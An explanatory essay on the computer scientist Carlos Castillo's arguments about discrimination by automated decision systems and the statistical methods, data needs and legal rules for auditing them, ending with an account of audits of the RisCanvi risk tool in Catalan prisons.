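# Carlos Castillo on the harms of automated decisions and how to audit them

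## Who Carlos Castillo is and what they argue

Carlos Castillo, also known as ChaTo, is a computer scientist in Barcelona who studies how software that makes or guides decisions about people can discriminate. Banks use such software to assess loan applications, employers use it to assess CVs, and prisons use it to estimate who will reoffend. Castillo argues that the organisations behind these systems should check whether the systems treat one group worse than another, because the people affected can rarely find out themselves.

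In a short biography, Castillo (2024), who uses they/them pronouns, describes a background in web mining (extracting patterns from web pages and user behaviour) and information retrieval (the study of search). They received a doctorate from the University of Chile in 2004 and worked at Yahoo's research labs until 2012. They then joined the Qatar Computing Research Institute, where they set up a team that processed social media messages during disasters. They began working on fairness in 2016. Castillo moved to Universitat Pompeu Fabra in 2017 and has held a research professorship there since 2021 from ICREA, a Catalan research institution. They co-chaired ACM FAT*, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, in 2020, and coordinated FINDHR, an EU-funded project on discrimination in algorithmic hiring, from 2022.

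Castillo has made the general case about automated decisions in talks, slides, interviews and short institutional texts. These make clear claims but give few numbers, which are in co-authored papers instead. Castillo's three books are on other subjects (disasters, influence in social media, search engine spam). Castillo's December 2024 CV lists eighteen press items on algorithmic discrimination, half of them from 2017. It also lists four impact assessments that Castillo and the consultancy Eticas carried out between 2018 and 2021 for clients in South America, the United States and Spain.

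Castillo has given talks to quite different audiences. The notice for Universitat de Barcelona's *Discriminación algorítmica* (2017) records a talk of that name to a legal philosophy seminar in May 2017. Castillo's list of talks includes the same title in English for a data and ethics event run by BCN Analytics in April 2018 and for the Max Planck Institute in Saarbrücken in April 2019. Castillo also recorded a podcast with four members of their research group, all of whom had Castillo as their doctoral supervisor. P2P Foundation's *Carlos Castillo on How Algorithm Bias Impacts Fairness and Accessibility* describes it as a discussion of how bias enters systems and how to measure it. In November 2023, Castillo joined a panel at the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona. According to Arnaiz-Rodríguez's *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2023), the question for the six speakers was how AI discriminates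 among populations and what that means for categories of race, gender and sexuality.

### The terms

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or advises the human who makes it. For example, a bank's website might refuse a loan within seconds. The advisory kind is called decision support, as when a program flags a patient and a doctor decides on the treatment. In slides for a talk, Canòdrom's *IA + Discriminación* (2023), Castillo distinguishes assessments based on a statistical instrument from those based on professional experience, and adds that many organisations combine the two.

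The line between deciding and advising is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Intel·ligència artificial* (2020), a report by Catalonia's data protection authority (Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades), collects more than fifty local examples. Karma Peiró, the journalist who compiled them (and whose doctorate Castillo was co-supervising by 2024), writes that in Catalan medicine and courts, the doctor or judge always makes the final decision. Hiring is different, because a personnel department that receives a thousand CVs a month cannot read them all, so its staff look only at those the software has let through, as Ramón López de Mántaras, an AI researcher at Spain's national research council, explains in the same report. The software supports the staff's decisions about those candidates, but it has already decided to reject the rest.

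An algorithmic audit examines a system's data, outputs and use to find errors, bias or breaches of rules. A bank does part of one when it compares last year's loan refusals for men and women with similar finances. An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may harm and how. An organisation writes it before using the system and updates it afterwards. A town council might write one before it lets software rank applications for housing aid.

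A protected group consists of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex or origin. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of that trait, as when a bank takes points off a mortgage application because the applicant is a woman. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected group still puts that group at a disadvantage. For example, if the bank's program takes points off for postcodes where most residents come from migrant families, those families are at a disadvantage even though the program does not use origin.

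Most of the difficulty is with indirect discrimination. In El País, Domínguez (2018) gives the example of Compas, a system that advises judges in the United States. It does not analyse race, but it advises against release more often for black defendants than for white ones. Whether such a gap amounts to discrimination depends on the fairness criterion, but excluding race from the variables does not rule it out.

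### The argument

Castillo first addressed the subject publicly in a 2016 tutorial at a data mining conference, in work that Sara Hajian led. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo (2016) argue that algorithms can discriminate on grounds such as gender, ethnicity or health status, and point to studies of online advertising. Three years later, Castillo opened the abstract of the Saarbrücken talk, which the Max Planck Institute for Informatics published, with almost the same sentence as in 2016 about algorithms having become pervasive in daily life.

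The harm begins with the records of past decisions that developers use to train a system, because those decisions contain past exclusion. Jordi Vitrià, a computer scientist at the University of Barcelona, gives an example in the Catalan authority's report. If a bank refused credit to women for thirty years, a system trained on its files will continue to do so. Castillo goes a little further in the 2019 abstract, writing that software "can reflect, or even amplify, the results of historical discrimination".

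The abstract includes no explanation of the amplification, but arithmetic shows one way it can happen. Suppose loan officers used to refuse 60 in 100 applicants from one district and 40 in 100 from another. A program that is given only the applicant's district, and predicts the most likely past decision, will refuse everybody from the first district and nobody from the second. The gap in refusal rates grows from 20 percentage points to 100, yet the program does as well as it can on the usual measure, which is how often it matches the officers' decisions.

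Castillo argues that deleting sex, origin and similar traits from the data does not reliably prevent discrimination, because other entries correlate with the deleted ones. For example, a postcode can indicate origin, and a gap in employment can indicate sex. Castillo writes that a "well trained" algorithm may still discriminate after the deletion. The discrimination therefore need not be intended or come from careless engineering, since a model that is good at finding patterns will also be good at finding traces of a removed trait.

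This is a different kind of error from the one Castillo described to Domínguez in November 2018, when discussing online advertising. There, a system detects a pattern that does not exist, for instance because someone clicked on an advertisement by mistake once or twice, and then acts as though the pattern were real. Castillo compared such errors to superstitions that machines acquire. More data should correct many of them, since two accidental clicks matter little among two thousand real ones. It will not correct the bank's problem, because the pattern in the bank's files is real and thirty more years of the same files would only confirm it.

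Automation can also spread harm more widely. Before banks automated loan decisions, a prejudiced branch manager did damage in one branch, but a single program applies the same rule in all of them. The 2019 abstract lists social media and sites for shopping, work, politics, education and dating as places where systems classify and rank people, so the same person may be subject to such a rule many times in different roles.

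A case in the Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades report shows how these steps fit together, though it long predates modern machine learning. In the 1980s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of the medical school at St George's Hospital in London, had about 2,500 applications a year to assess. He wrote a program that imitated earlier assessments and ran it alongside the school's examiners. The two agreed in 90 to 95 per cent of cases, which seemed to show that the program could take over. Four years later the school's management noticed how little diversity there was among the candidates, and the UK's Commission for Racial Equality accused the school of discrimination. The program had excluded about 60 people a year because they had non-European surnames or were women.

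Franglen's test could not have caught this bias because it measured agreement with the examiners, whose past decisions were the source of the bias. No applicant reported the problem because the sixty affected were only 2.4 per cent of the 2,500, and many others were rejected too. Nobody could tell from a single rejection that a surname had made the difference; that required looking at the whole intake.

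People today have rights that those applicants lacked. In the 2018 interview, Castillo said that European rules now let people see the automated profiles that companies hold on them, correct or delete them, and learn what information about them is being shared. Castillo added that few people bother. That is probably true, but the bigger problem is that those who do can see only their own profile. The same limit applies to a proposal by the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter, reported by Peiró, that a customer refused a mortgage should be able to ask the bank whether earning 10,000 euros more a year would have secured it. If the bank says yes, the customer has learned something useful but still can't tell whether the bank asks for that extra income from everyone or mainly from women.

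The last step is therefore measurement, which has to be done by someone with access to all the decisions. Castillo said in 2018 that computer systems can be wrong, and that the important thing is to know why and how to correct them.

The key words in the 2016 and 2019 texts are "can" and "may". The texts support the claim that some systems discriminate, and that good intentions and a clean list of variables do not guarantee that a system won't. They do not show how common the problem is, or that any particular system has it. That seems enough to justify a duty to check, at least where the decision is serious and checking is a small burden by comparison. It would not be enough to justify a ban, but the argument does not depend on one.

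### The objection from human bias

The people these systems replace or advise are also biased, and they are erratic. Peiró argues in the Catalan authority's report that humans vary their decisions with mood and tiredness, while algorithms always work in the same way, so a well-designed one is fair by the parameters its makers gave it. On this view, a consistent tool may well be better than a committee, even if it has inherited some of the committee's prejudices. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who supervised Castillo's doctorate, suggests another reason for using biased systems: in most applications, they are right more than 90 per cent of the time. Baeza-Yates then asks whether that is fair to the people they misjudge.

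Consistency does remove one kind of unfairness, where two similar applicants get different answers because one was considered before lunch. It doesn't help an applicant who would get the same wrong answer every time, as with the perfectly consistent program at St George's. Consistency also makes testing easier, an advantage the objection tends to leave out. An auditor can give a program the same application twice with only the surname changed, which is much harder to do with a committee.

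The objection is strongest on the comparison with human decisions. Castillo's general argument shows that a system can carry old discrimination forward, but not that it does worse than the people who would otherwise decide. An audit that looks only at the software's outputs will not show that either, so someone has to measure the human decisions as well.

Castillo concedes a fair amount here, though more through their work than in any direct reply. They do not assume that unaided humans are fair. Their CV lists a joint 2023 study of gender disparities in child custody sentencing in Spain and a joint 2024 study of gender bias in university students' satisfaction ratings. In the Canòdrom slides they describe two opposite mistakes, automation bias (always accepting a tool's output) and algorithmic aversion (always rejecting it). Counting the second as a mistake suggests that they don't think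 statistical tools are simply worse than people. Their example of a sensible middle is the use of SAVRY, an instrument for estimating the risk of violence in young people, which the expert neither fully trusts nor ignores. They do not accept that consistency alone is enough reason to trust a tool.

Castillo's emphasis has moved in the same direction. In an undated statement on ICREA's website, probably the older of two, Castillo describes working on automated risk assessment methods that satisfy fairness criteria, and on search and recommendation algorithms that give similar items similar exposure. In the 2024 statement, in ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, Castillo describes evaluating decision support tools for risk assessment and recruitment, as well as the datasets used in machine learning. The perspective is now "intersectional", which means it considers people who belong to several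 protected groups at once, such as women of migrant origin. Castillo's talks from 2017 to 2019 were about algorithmic discrimination, while the 2024 keynote at a European information retrieval conference was titled "Human factors and algorithmic fairness".

Castillo seems to have shifted attention from the algorithm to the people who use it, without changing their mind about the harm. They are also still working on making the tools better. The current projects on their home page include improving decision support for predicting recidivism.

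## How to test a system for discrimination

Castillo's slides for a 2023 Canòdrom talk, *Equidad algorítmica*, list three ways to discover discrimination: surveys or interviews, complaints, and statistical analysis. A later slide adds experiments. Surveys and complaints only work if people suspect that someone else got better treatment, and the applicants to St George's had little reason to suspect this. Most of the talk is therefore about statistics.

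An auditor first looks for an inequality in some result, such as loan refusals, and then controls for variables that might explain it by comparing only people who are alike in those respects. Castillo's slide gives the third step as an ellipsis, which seems reasonable because there is nearly always another variable to control for.

Experiments avoid that problem. The auditor submits matched pairs of applicants who differ only in a protected trait, so nothing else can explain a difference in treatment. Castillo cites a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with invented CVs under typically white and typically black American names. But this method mostly detects direct discrimination. An auditor who changes only the surname, for example, won't learn how the postcode affects the decision.

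### Two small tables of loans

Castillo shows the statistical method on six loan applicants. There are three men, two with jobs and one without, and the bank lends to all of them. It also lends to one woman with a job, but refuses another woman with a job and a woman without one. The women's refusal rate is the share of applicants who are female and refused, divided by the share who are female:

P(female, refused) / P(female) = (2/6) / (3/6) = 2/3

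According to the slide, a refusal rate above some threshold may be evidence of discrimination. The rate must also be compared with the men's, which is zero, because a bank that refused two thirds of all applicants, men and women alike, would exceed the threshold too.

Employment might explain the gap, so the next step is to control for it. Among the four applicants with jobs, the bank refused one of the two women and neither of the two men. Among the two without jobs, it refused the woman and accepted the man. The gap remains in both groups.

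Even so, six cases are too few to prove discrimination. If the bank had picked two of the six at random to refuse, both would have been women one time in five. With 600 applicants in the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but income or existing debt might still explain the gap. Controlling for a factor can also hide discrimination. If local employers discriminate against women, more women will be out of work, and an auditor who controls for employment will treat the resulting part of the gap in refusals as explained.

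Castillo's other table replaces sex with postcode and origin. The bank lends to all three applicants from postcode 8001, who are Spanish nationals, and refuses two of the three from 8002, who are foreign. The auditor may not have data on the applicants' origin. But if they find that the bank tends to refuse people from 8002, and know from another source that the people living there are foreign, the two facts together may be evidence of indirect discrimination.

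This works so well because everyone from 8002 in the table is foreign. Suppose instead that 100 people apply from a postcode, 60 of them foreign, and the bank refuses 50. It might have refused all 40 nationals and only 10 foreigners, or 50 foreigners and no nationals, so the refusal rate for foreigners could be anywhere from 17 to 83 per cent. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites earlier research that found such stand-ins for group membership unreliable for measuring disparities.

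### Independence and separation

Many systems predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan or commit another offence. Castillo gives two criteria for judging these predictions, and a system may meet one but fail the other.

Independence means that predictions are distributed alike in every group. For a tool that rates people as high or low risk of reoffending:

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

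Separation, which Castillo's slides call separability, means that the tool is right and wrong at the same rates in every group. The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. Both have to match:

P(high risk | reoffends, woman) = P(high risk | reoffends, man)

P(high risk | does not reoffend, woman) = P(high risk | does not reoffend, man)

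Here is an invented example with 200 people leaving prison.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| High risk, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| High risk, but do not reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| High-risk ratings in total | 50 | 32 |

This tool satisfies separation but not independence, since it rates 50 men and only 32 women as high risk.

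Castillo objects to independence because the groups may really differ. Women reoffend less than men, so a tool that predicts the same rate for both will overstate the rate for women. In the example, 70 of the 200 people reoffend, 50 men and 20 women. A tool that predicted the right total and split it equally would rate 35 men and 35 women as high risk. At least 15 women would get a false high-risk rating, and the tool would miss at least 15 men who reoffend.

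Even when a system satisfies separation, a high-risk rating can indicate a different chance of reoffending for men and women. In the table, 80 per cent of the men with that rating reoffend (40 of 50), but only 50 per cent of the women do (16 of 32). A judge who treats the rating as equally serious for everyone will be too harsh on the women who have it.

This isn't a defect of the particular numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it follows from the arithmetic whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Call the share of a group who reoffend p (the base rate), the false positive rate FPR, and the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses FNR (the false negative rate). The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend. Out of everyone in the group, a fraction p(1 − FNR) get a correct high-risk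 rating and a fraction (1 − p)FPR get a false one. PPV is the correct ratings divided by the sum of the two, and rearranging that gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never gives a false high-risk rating and both rates are zero. Suppose someone improves the tool so that a high-risk rating means an 80 per cent chance of reoffending for women too, while still catching 16 of the 20 women who reoffend. The women's false positive rate is then 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent, against 20 per cent for men. Among people who will not reoffend, men are now four times as likely as women to get a high-risk rating.

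The dispute over Compas, the American risk tool, was largely about this. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed Compas, replied that a high-risk score meant much the same for both groups. Chouldechova checked the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida and found that both were right. Reoffending rates there were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. With those rates, and with PPV and FNR equal across the groups, the equation gives black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high. Compas also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which raises the ratio further.

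So an auditor has to choose which measure to prioritise, and the equation doesn't settle that. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, and points out that the effect of a score depends on its use. A false high-risk rating does little harm if it leads to extra support, but a lot if it leads to a longer sentence. Where the rating leads to a penalty, the false positive rate probably deserves the most weight, because it measures how often people who would not have offended are penalised.

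Researchers also disagree about whether to use independence as a test when the system predicts reoffending. Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for this purpose and sets it aside. Zaccour and colleagues use it because records of reoffending depend on whom the police arrest, and American policing has a history of racial bias. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the records will overstate that group's reoffending, and a tool can satisfy separation on those records while being wrong about people's conduct. Castillo's objection to independence therefore depends on accurate outcome data. It seems fairly safe when comparing men and women, but less so when comparing groups that the police treat differently.

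### Rankings

A recruiter who searches a job site gets a ranked list of candidates and may look only at the top. Castillo sets three requirements for such lists: enough people from protected groups, consistent treatment of individuals, and proper representation of those groups.

In an earlier keynote, *Fairness and Transparency in Rankings*, Castillo (2021) matches each requirement to a harm. Sufficient presence prevents a group from losing out on jobs or customers. Consistent treatment prevents discrimination between individuals, so similar candidates should get similar places. Proper representation addresses demeaning results, which can occur even when many members of a group appear in the list. For example, Google returned sexualised pages for searches about black women around 2013.

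Presence is the easiest of these to measure. Castillo gives the example of a top-ten list and calculates how likely it is to include so few women if each place has a one-half probability of going to a woman. One woman or none would occur about 1 per cent of the time, and two or fewer about 5 per cent. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, lists with one or two women therefore fail the test. A list with three women passes, because three or fewer would occur 17 per cent of the time.

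The result depends heavily on the probability the auditor assumes. If a fifth of the qualified candidates are women, a top ten with no women would occur by chance almost 11 per cent of the time, so it would pass the test. One short list is weak evidence either way, so an auditor needs to examine many searches.

The order of the list matters too, because a top ten with five women passes easily even if they hold the bottom five places. Castillo therefore also applies the test to the top one, the top two and so on. This list fails at the fourth place, because four men in a row would occur only 6 per cent of the time. A list that has to pass ten tests will sometimes fail one by chance, so the full method adjusts the cut-off. Another measure gives each place a value for how much attention it gets. In a formula from the keynote, this value falls with the logarithm of the position, which gives the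 five women in this list on average 54 per cent of the men's exposure.

### The data an audit needs

Castillo ends the Canòdrom slides by listing the four kinds of data these tools require: the system's inputs, the groups people belong to, the system's predictions, and the actual outcomes. Testing for independence requires only group membership and predictions. Testing for separation also requires outcomes, and an auditor who wants to control for other explanations needs the inputs.

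This conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that a system should collect only the personal data it needs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, as quoted in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020). A loan program can work without the applicant's ethnic origin, so the bank has a good reason not to ask for it. But without that information, Castillo says in the slides, nobody can establish that the people who were treated worse suffered discrimination.

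The case against asking people for demographic data is serious. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* describes harms from collecting it, including misclassifying people's identities and using their data in ways they did not expect. It adds that these risks are greatest for marginalised groups, who are also the people an audit is supposed to protect.

#### The REM!X audit

Castillo faced this problem when he helped audit REM!X, a prototype app that suggested activities to help people with stress and anxiety. Alpha Health, a team within the telecoms company Telefónica, developed the app and had the consultancy Eticas audit it, mostly during 2019. Castillo joined for the part on the algorithm. The results are in Martín Zamorano, Galdon Clavell and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics Audit*, and in a conference paper, Galdon Clavell, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Algorithms*.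 Alpha Health's head of ethics, Oliver Smith, co-authored the conference paper, so the audit was not fully independent.

The auditors at Eticas planned to sort users into groups, decide which groups to protect, choose measures of bias, and compare the groups with confidence intervals. They couldn't, because Alpha Health had removed information on gender, age, education and location to minimise data, and none of the training data contained protected traits. Eticas had made its own bias test impossible by recommending, for privacy, that Alpha Health collect less data, particularly on gender and location.

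Martín Zamorano and colleagues looked for indirect evidence instead. They read the app's suggestions, internal documents, and user reviews in Google's app store, and interviewed Alpha Health's staff. Some suggestions, such as horse riding or a weekend away, cost money that not every user had. The app suggested enjoying Christmas but no other religious festival. It also suggested painting one's nails, with a picture of a woman's hands, and the auditors could not tell whether women got this suggestion more often than men.

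Judging by the name or picture, 61 of the 206 reviews appeared to come from women and about 23 from men. The app mainly recommended whatever was already popular, so a female majority could have shifted the suggestions towards women's preferences and driven men away. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is weak because over half the reviews gave no clear sign of the reviewer's gender, and people who write reviews may not resemble other users.

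The auditors found no direct evidence of discrimination and judged the risk low. That judgement may well be right, because the suggestions were voluntary and the app did not distribute jobs or money. But it rests on the low stakes, since the auditors could not measure how the app treated different groups. They decided against a trial with sensitive data because they considered it out of proportion to the risk. For future products, they recommended collecting data on protected traits during testing, even if the finished system would not keep it, and running algorithm trials with more than 200 people.

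#### How much bad data distorts an audit

That figure of 200 looks too low given the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues. They trained models on two public datasets, one covering about 25,800 people on parole in the US state of Georgia and the other covering health insurance in New York. They kept 30 per cent of each dataset for auditing, measured the gap between racial groups, and repeated the audit with worse data to see how often the answer changed.

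In one case, the model's predictions put Black people at a disadvantage of 7 percentage points. With samples of 1,000 people, over 10 per cent of the audits wrongly suggested a disadvantage for white people. With 500 people, a quarter did. Such reversals were very unlikely for heavily biased models, so a small sample may be enough to detect heavy bias but not a moderate gap.

Missing inputs also made estimates less reliable when the auditors had to run the model themselves on incomplete records. For the insurance model, losing only two or three of the less important variables made the estimates unreliable. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the real ones, gave the worst results. At most 8 per cent of the estimates from it fell within the range that the full data gave, and one of the four generators made every model look fair.

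In a plain-language summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) conclude that incomplete data tend to hide disparities, so people should take a disparity seriously even if the data behind it are imperfect. This is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Small samples can overstate or understate a disparity, and in their simulations a fair model could look biased when only the disadvantaged group's records had gaps.

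One form of privacy protection worked well. The organisation can release only the counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, with a little random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's record. With the full audit samples and moderate noise, every estimate stayed within the expected range. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such counts, without the noise, to examine the tax authority's fraud detection system for childcare benefits, and the counts later served as evidence of indirect discrimination. However, these counts don't help an auditor find the cause of a gap between groups. All the simulations also assume that someone has recorded each person's group, and REM!X lacked that information.

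#### What the AI Act now allows

European law has moved towards letting organisations collect that information for testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, with a broader Article 4a. The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring. The new one also covers organisations that use those systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

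All of them may now process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and the results in *Access Denied* should make that easier to show. They must also secure the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the "strictly necessary" test in January 2026.

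The special categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, as the gloss in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* shows. REM!X's makers would therefore not have needed this exception to keep gender and age for testing. They would have needed only a good enough reason under the ordinary rule on minimisation. Article 4a would now give them a legal way to keep data on ethnic origin or religion for testing.

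For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, the article would create no duty to look for bias. It would also forbid sharing the sensitive data with other parties or giving them access to it, which seems to rule out handing the records to an outside auditor. A company could probably still release counts for each group, but the auditor would have to trust that the company had counted correctly.

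## Auditing RisCanvi, the risk tool in Catalan prisons

Since 2009, Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi, whose name joins the Catalan words for risk and change. Pascual (2021) reported in the El País article *RisCanvi* that the prison service wanted better forecasts, particularly for low-risk prisoners who sometimes stayed inside without any leave. In 2007 the service approached a University of Barcelona research group led by the psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo. The group chose the risk factors after analysing 800 cases.

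### How the tool works

Most prisoners first get a ten-item screening, which covers factors such as a history of violence, drug or alcohol problems, and family support. The result is low or high risk. A high result leads to the full version, which has 43 items and adds a medium level. People convicted of violent offences go straight to the full version. Staff repeat the assessment every six months. Both versions estimate five risks: violent reoffending, reoffending of any kind, violence in prison, self-harm, and breaking the terms of a sentence, for example by not returning from leave.

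The calculation can be simple enough to do by hand. The official audit of the tool, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), lists the points for violence in prison in the screening version:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Already sentenced, not awaiting trial | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 |
| Conduct problems in prison | 3 |
| Drug or alcohol problems | 3 |
| Lack of money | 2 |

The cut-off for high risk is five points. A sentenced prisoner with a history of violence and no money has two points, which counts as low risk. The same person awaiting trial has five, which is high, but would have only three with some money in the bank. Poverty alone can change the result. At this stage a high result only leads to a longer assessment, so the immediate harm is small, but the example shows how indirect discrimination could arise.

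In 2010, experts chose the weights for the risks of violent reoffending, violence in prison and self-harm, and nobody has changed them since. For the other two risks, the developers switched in 2017 to logistic regression, a statistical method that calculates the weights from past cases. The tool also uses sex, age and nationality, so an auditor with access to the records can compare groups, which the auditors of REM!X could not do.

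Staff can change the tool's result. About a hundred of them are validators, who check whether the calculated risk fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, the head of the prison service's rehabilitation unit, said that validators agreed with the tool in at least 95 per cent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. He told Pascual that staff changed the result in 1 per cent of cases.

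The result then informs decisions about leave, transfers between prisons, open prison and parole. Martínez Cristóbal (2026) describes in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* how treatment boards, made up of prison staff from several professions, make proposals that prison supervision judges assess. Someone rated high risk may still be allowed out. Marian Martínez, a psychologist in the prison service, told Pascual that the rating might mean a shorter leave or an electronic tag.

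### What Castillo said in 2021

Castillo had been analysing RisCanvi's data for about two years when they spoke to Pascual in July 2021. They said they had so far found no evidence of large discrimination, and that the tool was not drastically better or worse than similar ones abroad. They put its AUC at about 0.7.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. RisCanvi's AUC of about 0.7 means that it ranks about seven in ten such pairs correctly. Castillo added that people given the same 43 items do about as well, and concluded that the tool's main strength is its choice of items, more than its arithmetic.

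Castillo also warned that criminal justice data are among the most biased there are, because someone's imprisonment results from many layers of exclusion. This limits their own finding, because a test for separation depends on how accurate the records of reoffending are.

In November 2021 Castillo told El Periódico that RisCanvi worked well but that this did not guarantee it would continue to do so (Planas Bou, 2021, *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir a qué presos concede*). Castillo was concerned that nobody monitored the tool yearly or had studied its social impact. They also told AlgorithmWatch that they did not find it inaccurate or biased but that it should have had an impact assessment.

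The record supports Castillo on monitoring. For violent reoffending, the full version's AUC was 0.80 in 2010 and 0.69 in 2017, according to figures that Dribia Data Research collected. Part of the fall may be due to the 2010 test, in which the developers used the same data they had built the tool from. The 2017 figure came from a review by an outside firm, Kernel Analytics, yet the experts' weights for violent reoffending stayed the same afterwards. Camps nevertheless told AlgorithmWatch that there had been no external audit in eleven years. He also said there were no statistics on how the tool performed for women or foreigners, because its purpose was to assess individuals.

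### What 77 per cent means

In 2021 the only public figures on the tool's accuracy came from a 2014 reoffending report by CEJFE, the Justice Department's research centre. The two newspapers reported them very differently. Pascual wrote that 77 per cent of the prisoners rated medium or high risk reoffended. Planas Bou also gave a 77 per cent success rate, but added that 42.7 per cent of non-reoffenders were rated medium or high risk, and that 4.6 per cent of the low-risk prisoners reoffended. Those figures are consistent only if 77 per cent is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated medium or high risk, and if about 11 per cent of all the prisoners reoffended.

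The original table confirms this. Martínez Garay (2016) reprints it in *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia* and criticises the report for blurring the difference. The table covers 648 people who finished their sentences in 2010 and were followed until the end of 2013, of whom 70 reoffended violently. The tool had flagged 301 people as medium or high risk, including 54 of the 70 reoffenders (77 per cent). Only 18 per cent of the people it flagged reoffended violently.

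For 1,000 releases at the same rates, the numbers are:

| | Reoffend violently | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 83 | 381 | 464 |
| Low risk | 25 | 511 | 536 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

If Pascual's version were right, about 357 of the 464 flagged people would have reoffended, more than three times as many as the 108 who reoffended in the whole group. Using the general reoffending rate, which Planas Bou gives as 30.2 per cent, instead of 10.8 per cent would also be misleading, because 44 per cent of the flagged people would then appear to reoffend.

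The levels do contain information. Violent reoffending was 26 per cent among high-risk prisoners and 5 per cent among low-risk ones, but at the medium level it was only 12 per cent, barely above the overall average. Martínez Garay distinguishes relative from absolute risk because a high-risk prisoner is nearly six times as likely to reoffend violently as a low-risk one, yet about three in four high-risk prisoners don't. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean that a prisoner will probably reoffend violently has misunderstood the rating.

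AlgorithmWatch repeated the misreading of the 77 per cent but also reported the criticism, describing more than four in five predictions of reoffending as wrong. That is a little harsh, because a medium rating is not really a prediction that someone will reoffend, and some people may have avoided reoffending because staff acted on the rating. Low predictive values are also common among such tools internationally. But the 2014 report's conclusion that RisCanvi had performed excellently at identifying reoffenders is too generous, since the tool identified them by flagging almost half of everyone.

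### The official audit

Dribia Data Research, a Barcelona data firm, examined RisCanvi in late 2022 and again from June to October 2023, and finished its corrected report in January 2024. It had far better access than any outsider, as the prison service supplied about 220,000 assessments of 44,605 prisoners from 2010 to 2021, with records of later incidents in prison. To study reoffending after release, Dribia used CEJFE's data on people who left prison in 2015 and were followed until 2020. These data covered only about 2,200 people for each version of the tool.

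The auditors saw the source code only in the second phase, as text files. They rebuilt all ten calculations, one for each risk in each version, and compared their results with RisCanvi's. In six of the ten, fewer than 1 per cent of the results differed; the highest share was 8 per cent, for self-harm in the full version. They found a cut-off that was 0.97 in the code but 3.20 in the documentation. The code itself had no documentation, and any change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier.

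For the full version, the audit gives these results, counting only a high risk as a positive prediction:

| Risk | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 28% | 10% |
| Any reoffending | 0.65 | 19% | 6% |
| Violence in prison | 0.75 | 56% | 21% |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 49% | 12% |
| Breaking a sentence | 0.64 | 44% | 24% |

Castillo's figure of about 0.7 is about right for reoffending. The true positive rates are low partly because the cut-offs limit false alarms and so miss many people. Counting medium risk as well raises the true positive rate for violent reoffending to 55 per cent and the false positive rate to 31 per cent. Every cut-off involves this trade-off, and Dribia advises against choosing one on technical grounds alone. The screening for breaking a sentence is bad. It caught none of the people who later did so, and its AUC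 was 0.57, not much better than guessing.

#### Errors by group

Dribia compared error rates by sex, age and nationality, and accepted ratios between groups from 0.8 to 1.2. It looked at missed cases in the screening, because people rated low risk get no further assessment, and at false positives in the full version, because these can lead to restrictions. In its summary, Dribia reported no serious discriminatory bias in the full version. For reoffending of any kind, the full version's false positive rate for foreigners was 0.56 times the rate for Spaniards, so Spaniards were wrongly flagged more often. The rate for people under 30 was 1.2 times the rate for older prisoners, the upper limit of the accepted range.

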